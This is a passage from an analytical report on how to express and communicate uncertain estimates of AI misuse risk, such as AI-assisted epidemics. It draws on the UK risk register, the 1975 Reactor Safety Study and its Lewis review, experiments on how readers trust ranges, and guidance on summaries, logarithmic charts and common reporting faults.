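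The score also depends on what officials assess and over what period. They assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats change faster. A risk with a 1.5% chance each year therefore scores 3 if it is malicious (3% over two years) and 4 if it is not (7% over five).

The way officials group events can also change their likelihood scores. In its Strategic National Risk Assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security merged chemical and biological attacks on the food supply into a single event, according to *Adversarial Events*, an unclassified description of the assessment's terrorism estimates. On the British scale, two independent attacks with a 0.8% chance each would both score 2. A single entry covering both would have a chance of about 1.6% and score 3.

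A verbal probability term can cover a wider range than any of these bands. British intelligence analysts use "remote chance" for any probability up to 5%, according to coverage of an earlier register by The Record, a cybersecurity news site. That phrase includes the register's three lowest bands, so it would apply to both of Righetti's central estimates, with and without AI.

#### The reasonable worst case

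The likelihood scores refer to a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which the guide defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and the likelihood of this happening within five years is between 5% and 25%.

Officials chose one such scenario for each risk so that they could compare risks fairly. In guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they say they wanted to avoid comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Hospital planners also need a concrete scenario, rather than a probability distribution, to decide what supplies to order.

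The same method is much less useful for deciding whether to release an AI model, because expected harm depends on every outcome, including the extremes. A 1% chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people contributes 100,000 expected deaths, as many as a 20% chance of one that kills 500,000. If officials exclude the first as highly unlikely, they leave out half the expected harm. The guide doesn't give the probability below which an extreme is too unlikely to include, so two departments could use different cutoffs.

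### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published probabilities for accidents that had never happened. For its *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen spent three years and about $4 million working out how a reactor's fuel could melt. They broke each accident down into operator mistakes and failures of parts such as pumps and valves. Records existed for many of these, and the team combined their probabilities into an overall probability.

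The 1975 Reactor Safety Study puts the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It estimates that most melts would kill nobody soon afterwards, but a few could kill thousands. The executive summary compares the risk from the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980 with the risk from other disasters.

| Event that kills 1,000 or more people | Estimated frequency in the United States |
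|---|---|
| Explosion | Once in 120 years |
| Fire | Once in 200 years |
| Release of toxic gas | Once in 1,000 years |
| Plane crash | Once in 2,000 years |
| Meteorite | Once in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | Once in 1,000,000 years |

The summary gives the uncertainty of the reactor figures only in notes under its charts. The probabilities might be five times too high or too low, and the numbers of deaths might be wrong by a factor of four. The frequency in the last row of the table could therefore be anywhere from once in 200,000 years to once in 5 million years.

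No value in that range would change the order of the table, because the probability of a plane crash with 1,000 deaths is 500 times the central estimate for reactors. If the range was right, readers who cared only about this ranking lost little by missing the notes.

The choice of which deaths to count mattered far more. The table includes only people who would die soon after the accident, because Rasmussen's team had no comparable figures for delayed deaths from the other disasters. Elsewhere in the summary, they estimate that an accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor, or 1 in 10,000 across 100 reactors, would cause 170 extra cancers a year. Most would appear over a few decades, so the total would be in the thousands.

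If delayed cancers count as deaths, an accident with at least 1,000 victims becomes about 100 times as likely. The gap between reactors and plane crashes then shrinks from 500-fold to fivefold, and the fivefold error in the notes would be enough to close it. This comparison is rough, since some patients would survive and other disasters can also cause delayed deaths. Still, counting delayed cancers could reverse a ranking that was otherwise secure, and readers of the main comparison could not have known this.

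Rasmussen's team did not judge whether the risk was acceptable and wrote that a broader segment of society should decide. But readers who saw the risk from reactors listed beside the risk from meteorites could easily have thought the matter was settled.

### The Lewis review

In 1977 the NRC asked a group of seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. Some members had criticised it, some had defended it, and others had not been involved. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method as an important advance. They could not determine whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much.

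Their reasons were that the team had too little data on many failures, used some incorrect statistical methods, and did not carry uncertainty consistently from one stage of the calculation to the next. The team had also struggled with *common-cause failures*, where one event disables several systems at once.

Suppose a pump and its backup each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. But if 1% of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a fire that damages both, they fail together about once in 90,000 attempts, or 11 times as often. A misuse estimate can likewise be too low if it treats linked factors as independent.

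Errors in the other direction made the overall bias hard to judge. The team did not account for operators improvising in an emergency, which made accidents look more likely than they were. It also used cautious assumptions inherited from safety regulation.

There was too little operating experience to settle the question. No commercial reactor had melted down in several hundred years of combined operation, but 300 years without a meltdown is compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 100 per reactor per year (at the 95% confidence level), which is 200 times the study's estimate. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk was well below that upper limit.

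His doubt also applies to Righetti's model. Fifty years without an epidemic of the kind Righetti describes would rule out only annual probabilities above about 6%, and his central estimate without AI is 0.15%. The gap between that limit and his estimate depends on the model and the judgements that went into it.

#### How much too narrow?

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report from the contractor Science Applications, later estimated the error that Lewis and colleagues couldn't quantify. It compared the Lewis review with earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, and concluded that the most likely correction would make the error bars 13 times wider.

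If that factor applies to the ratio of top to bottom, the 25-fold range for the probabilities becomes about 325-fold, wider than Righetti's range for deaths. With a lognormal distribution and an unchanged median, the wider range would nearly triple the mean. But the same report concluded that the study's mean was already about 12 times too high. If so, the risk was probably lower than the published figure, even though the uncertainty was much greater. A decision-maker who learns only that a range is too narrow therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimate.

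Industry experts differed in how they described the error. According to *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, EPRI had concluded that the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so. A reader could hardly tell from the word "greatly" alone whether the dispute was about a factor of two or a factor of 13.

#### The executive summary

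Lewis and colleagues were especially critical of the executive summary, which the public and policymakers read far more than the rest. They found that it didn't fully convey the consequences of accidents or the uncertainty in the probabilities, and that people had misused it in debates about reactor safety. Some had treated the study as proof that the risk was acceptable, a question Rasmussen's team had declined to judge.

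Lewis and colleagues called the main report "inscrutable" because they found it very hard to follow any calculation from beginning to end. This also made peer review difficult, and they considered peer review the best way to make such a complex study credible.

According to WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC then disowned the executive summary and said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. The NRC was more careful with the successor study, NUREG-1150, which covered five American plants. It asked for a peer review of the 1989 draft because it expected the results to play a significant role in its policy on severe accidents.

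Other results of the Rasmussen study remained useful, such as its findings on which kinds of accident contributed most to the risk, including small leaks and human error. Such a ranking can be right even when the overall probability is far off, if the error affects every type of accident about equally. Lewis and colleagues wanted the NRC to use these findings much more when deciding what to inspect and study. By 1978, the industry had dealt with a faulty valve arrangement that the study had found to be the main cause of core melts in one type of reactor.

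Their advice on absolute probabilities was stricter. Where the data were too thin, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge, give bounds at most, and not be pressed for a number they couldn't estimate. A government following this advice for AI misuse could still publish a range, but it would have to explain which parts came from data and which from judgement.

### One estimate in several formats

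Suppose a government would accept at most a 5% chance of an AI-assisted epidemic over two years. Righetti's range of 0.3% to 24% includes values above and below that limit. Assuming a lognormal distribution, there is about a 25% chance that the true risk exceeds the limit.

| Format | What readers would see | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| General verbal judgement | The risk is substantially uncertain | Nothing about the limit |
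| Capability ratio | AI makes one step several times more likely to succeed | Nothing about the limit |
| Verbal likelihood scale | "Remote chance" | The risk is acceptable |
| Single likelihood score | 3 out of 5, or 1% to 5% | The risk is acceptable |
| Central estimate, with the range in a note | 2% | The risk is acceptable, unless they read the note |
| Central estimate and range together | 2%, with a range of 0.3% to 24% | The answer depends on where in the range the true risk lies |
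| Probability of each band | 25% in the two bands above the limit | There is a one in four chance that the risk is too high |

The verbal scale and the single score are the most misleading of these formats because readers can mistake them for a complete answer. A reader told only that the risk is very uncertain at least knows there is more to ask. Officials with access to the classified assessment may see more detail than the public register contains, but members of the public who want to judge the officials' decision have only the score.

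Giving a probability for each band works best when the limit is also a boundary between bands. If the government would accept a risk of at most 3%, readers might see a 70% chance that the risk was above 1% and a 25% chance that it was above 5%. They could then tell only that the chance of its exceeding 3% was between 25% and 70%. They would need the full distribution to calculate the actual figure, which is about 38%.

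## Writing the risk report for the person who decides

A decision-maker can misread even a report that gives the full distribution. Psychologists have tested how people respond to uncertain numbers, mostly in news stories and official statistics. Their results help with writing a misuse risk report, but the largest experiments used much narrower ranges than analysts give for AI misuse.

### Whether a range costs the writer trust

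Some analysts leave out ranges because they fear that readers will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a 7-point scale, was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the figure alone and the figure with a range was not statistically significant.

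Across the four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and adding the sentence lowered it by 0.55. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) The range barely affected trust in the source of the number, while the sentence lowered it by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust.

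*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A range lowered trust in a hospitalisation figure by 0.15 points out of 7 and did not significantly affect trust in the source. In a second study, in the UK, a range did not significantly lower trust in the figure or the source, even when the figure was a forecast of deaths. But Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, also reports mixed results. Across several studies, 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

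| Experiment | People | Widest range shown | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, online | 4,249 | Fall in unemployment of 17,000 to 215,000 | 13 |
| van der Bles and colleagues, BBC News | 1,531 | Unemployment rate of 3.7% to 4.1% | 1.1 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | 10,519 | 10% to 34% of patients | 3.4 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | 2,309 | 371 to 1,081 deaths a day | 2.9 |

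Righetti's range for deaths with AI is about 250-fold, and the closest range tested in these experiments was 13-fold, so they can't show how readers would react to Righetti's. The 13-fold range significantly lowered trust when it appeared alone, but not when it appeared beside a best estimate.

Trust is also only part of what matters to a decision-maker. In one of the online experiments, people who saw a range four times as wide as others did not rate the number as significantly more uncertain. In the UK study by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a range rated the number as no more uncertain than did people who saw no range. Trust may have held up partly because the range had so little effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers had no context for judging whether a range was wide. In a misuse report, the acceptance criterion can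 supply that context.

### What readers imagine inside a range

A range doesn't show which of its values are more probable, so readers have to guess. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes studies by Dieckmann and colleagues, who showed people ranges and asked how likely the values within them were. About as many people thought all the values were equally likely as thought the middle ones were more likely, and a few thought the extremes were the most likely. When the researchers added a best estimate and a confidence level, fewer people thought that all the values were equally likely or that the extremes were the most likely.

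These guesses matter much more when the range is wide. If every value between 1,200 and 305,000 deaths were equally likely, the average would be about 153,000, more than ten times Righetti's median.

Training may not be enough to prevent misreadings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. Only about 2% rejected all six, and more experienced people did no better. In a later Chinese study, about 90% of 362 participants accepted at least one false statement.

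Part of this problem does not arise in a misuse report. People often mistakenly think that a particular 95% confidence interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. That reading is correct for a *credible interval*, which expresses an analyst's own uncertainty and is what most misuse estimates provide. The report should therefore call these ranges credible intervals. Righetti called his ranges confidence intervals in his instructions to reviewers and changed the term after someone corrected him.

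#### Words for probabilities

Verbal probabilities are harder to interpret consistently than numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its phrases fixed meanings, such as a probability below 10% for "very unlikely". Budescu, Por and colleagues tested these phrases on 25 samples of people in 24 countries (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). Readers interpreted them as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the phrases brought their interpretations closer to the official meanings.

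Readers' tendency to interpret probabilities as closer to 50% than the analyst intended matters most for rare disasters, because reading a 1% risk as 10% overstates it tenfold. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* also cites evidence that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a severe outcome. "Unlikely" may therefore suggest a higher probability for an epidemic than for a phishing attack, even if the analyst means the same number.

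### Manski's argument and the opposing worry

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) criticises analysts who publish exact predictions that their evidence can't support. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of US legislation. In March 2010 it predicted that a health care reform would cut the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the result depended on how employers, insurers and patients would respond.

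Manski argues that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. An analyst can always reach a single number by making strong enough assumptions, and another analyst can reach a different number from other assumptions. Policymakers then see two exact figures that contradict each other, without being told that the evidence is compatible with both. They also lose the chance to hedge, pay for better evidence or plan for being wrong. Manski retells a possibly apocryphal story in which President Lyndon Johnson rejects an economist's forecast because it is given as a range.

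The opposing worry is that a very wide range lets readers choose the end they prefer. With Righetti's range of $10 billion to $1 trillion, a developer that wants to release a model can accurately quote the bottom, and a campaigner who wants to block the release can just as accurately quote the top.

Some evidence supports this worry. Dieckmann and colleagues found that people's motives and worldviews affected which values in a range they thought most likely. By contrast, van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to a range around a migration figure. But the top of that range was less than twice the bottom, which left people little room to favor one end, and the question was about trust.

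Showing the shape of the distribution is more promising than replacing the range with one number. In the studies by Dieckmann and colleagues, people's motives had less effect when a graph made the correct shape clear, and in one case the effect apparently vanished. A single number wouldn't remove the problem, because each side could look for an analyst whose number it liked.

Manski often prefers bounds with no probabilities inside them, because the probabilities would need assumptions nobody can defend. That is honest, but it leaves readers to imagine the shape of the distribution for themselves. An analyst who can defend only bounds should write that no value inside them has more support than any other, and leave out the mean and the exceedance probability.

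### A one-page summary

The summary below has ten entries. The middle column explains what to write, and the last column contains Righetti's estimate for AI-assisted epidemics. A dash means his report doesn't include that entry.

| Entry | What to write | Righetti's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Every release condition under consideration, including no release | — |
| Criterion | The limit, its unit, period and baseline, the statistic it applies to, and the date someone set it | $100 billion of harm, his reading of OpenAI's "severe harm"; no statistic |
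| Median | Added harm per year | 12,000 deaths, or about $100 billion |
| Mean | Added harm per year, and where the analyst cut off the tail | — |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | The range of added harm | $10 billion and $1 trillion |
| Exceedance probability | The chance that the true figure is above the limit | — |
| Switching values | The two or three inputs most likely to change the verdict, each with its plausible range | — |
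| Disagreement among experts | The spread between people, and the question that divides them most | Total deaths with AI: 14,000 (Righetti), 8,000 (all reviewers), 7,000 (subject experts); some reviewers' ranges for an input don't overlap |
| What the model leaves out | Each omission, and whether it would raise or lower the figure | States and larger groups, other weapons, illness and economic losses (all raise it); safeguards (lower it) |
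| Verdict under each option | Passes, fails or depends, with the condition | — |

Righetti's report reasonably leaves five of the ten entries blank. It covers hypothetical future systems, so there was no release to decide on, and it states that it does not directly make such decisions. A developer that relied on his estimate would have to fill in the blanks. It could work out the mean and the exceedance probability from his figures, roughly as in the earlier calculations, but only the developer can provide the options and the statistic.

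The entry for the mean includes a question about the tail because assumptions about the tail can change the mean a lot. Righetti's instructions to reviewers include an example in which deaths follow a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million. The mean is 2.7 million, but it falls to 1.7 million if the analyst rules out anything above 10 million.

A switching value is easier to use when its plausible range is beside it. Righetti's median comes to $105 billion before rounding, so the entry for one of his inputs could read:

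> Deaths per epidemic: the median passes below 2.4 million. Central estimate 2.5 million, plausible range 100,000 to 10 million.

A reader can see at once that the verdict on the median is close to a coin toss.

When experts disagree, a decision-maker needs to know why, as well as how far apart their estimates are. Four of Righetti's eleven reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become terrorists, and two thought the opposite. Some expected AI to make a bigger difference than Righetti did, while another didn't believe that AI would solve the technical problems for a lone attacker. A decision-maker who knows this can ask for evidence on those questions. Comments such as "I lose track of what I think as I work through" also show how hard the task was.

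A report should say whether each omission makes the estimate too high or too low, and by how much if the analyst knows. Righetti's main scenario excludes AI that helps to discover new viruses, but he estimates its effect separately. Including it would raise the estimates fourfold, to a median of 52,000 deaths a year and about $440 billion in added harm.

The last entry should connect each verdict to its condition. For the cyber example discussed earlier, it might read:

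> Vetted access meets the $1 billion limit at the central estimate of $0.32 billion. It would exceed the limit if vetting let through more than about three times as much misuse as assumed.

A one-page summary can't replace the model behind it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, calls for "transparent and tiered disclosure" and for institutions that keep risk models up to date. The summary could be the public tier, with the sensitive inputs available to regulators and auditors. It should have a date and a version number, since a new estimate may reverse the verdict. Righetti also published an interactive copy of his model, so readers who dispute an input can change it and see the result.

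### Logarithmic axes and exceedance curves

On an ordinary axis, where equal distances represent equal amounts, the lower half of Righetti's distribution would be unreadable. If a chart 20 centimetres wide ran from zero to his 95th percentile of 305,000 deaths, his median of 14,000 would be less than a centimetre from the left edge and his 5th percentile of 1,200 would be less than a millimetre from it.

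On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples. If the same chart runs from 100 to 1,000,000, each tenfold increase takes up 5 centimetres:

| Figure | Deaths per year | Distance from the left edge |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1,200 | 5.4 cm |
| Median | 14,000 | 10.7 cm |
| Mean (calculated) | 58,000 | 13.8 cm |
| 95th percentile | 305,000 | 17.4 cm |

The whole range is now readable, but the chart makes large differences look small. The mean is 3 centimetres to the right of the median, although it is four times as large. The step from 100,000 to 1,000,000 deaths looks the same as the step from 100 to 1,000, although it adds a thousand times as many deaths. A logarithmic axis also has no zero, so it can't show the possibility that a model adds no harm. Analysts should label the axis with ordinary numbers instead of powers of ten, draw the limit as a line, and mark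 both the median and the mean.

They can also show which values are more likely. *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs* suggests a "cat's eye" graphic, which overlays the bell curve on the interval so that the graphic is widest where the true value is most likely. A lognormal distribution has the same shape on a logarithmic axis.

An *exceedance curve* shows the probability that the true figure is higher than each value on the horizontal axis. It starts near 100% on the left and falls towards zero. Righetti's published figures give three points on one: a 95% chance of more than 1,200 deaths a year, a 50% chance of more than 14,000 and a 5% chance of more than 305,000. To find the exceedance probability, a reader draws a vertical line at the limit and reads the curve's height there. People who disagree about the limit can use the same chart, because a different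 limit only moves the line.

Risk analysts also use a curve that looks almost identical but shows the chance that an event will kill at least a certain number of people in a given year. This curve is often used in studies of industrial accidents. The two curves can show very different probabilities for the same number of deaths. On Righetti's figures with AI, there is about a 60% chance that *expected* deaths are above 10,000 a year, but about a 1% chance that an epidemic will kill at least 10,000 people in a given year. The caption should therefore specify whether the curve shows the analyst's uncertainty about an average or the chance of an event.

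### Common faults and how to spot them

A reader can detect many reporting faults without access to the model.

| Fault | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| A median labelled as expected harm | The figure is close to the square root of (bottom × top), although the range is wide |
| An upper bound presented as a forecast | The figure is the product of every factor's highest value, or follows "up to" with no probability attached |
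| A statistic chosen after the result | The criterion names no statistic, and the report gives only one that passes |
| A range given without the criterion | Multiplying the whole range by ten would not change a word of the conclusion |
| A total presented as an increase | The figure matches the estimate with AI, before anyone subtracts the estimate without it |
| A label that contradicts the arithmetic | Multiplying the published inputs gives a very different result |

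The square-root test works because the median of a lognormal distribution is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. For Righetti's estimate without AI it gives:

√(146 × 35,000) ≈ 2,260

That is close to the 2,000 he labels "expected deaths", whereas the mean would be about 8,000.

His conclusion also equates the added risk with 14,000 deaths a year, but that is his total with AI, and the increase is 12,000. The mistake matters little here because the baseline is small. In the cyber model by Anterola and colleagues, where existing damage is $500 billion a year and AI adds $67.9 billion, the same mistake would overstate the added harm more than eightfold.

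The last fault in the table is easy to miss. Righetti's parameter table lists 67% as the share of capable biologists who "would still be caught or stopped". But his later figure of 22,000 biologists who could carry out an attack fits only if 67% is the share who would *not* be caught:

150,000 × 20% × 67% ≈ 20,000

Following the label as printed would give an answer of about 10,000. His results don't seem to depend on the wrong label, but a reader who relied on it to enter a new value would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

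An upper bound is hardest to recognise when the report doesn't list the factors behind it. Readers can tell that Anthropic's figure of 1 in 50 per decade is an upper bound because the company also gave ranges for the factors behind that figure.

Readers can rarely prove from a single report that someone chose the statistic after seeing the result. Comparing several reports can reveal more, such as a developer using the median for a model with a wide range of estimates and the 95th percentile for one with a narrow range. The best protection is a dated copy of the criterion that names the statistic and predates the estimate.
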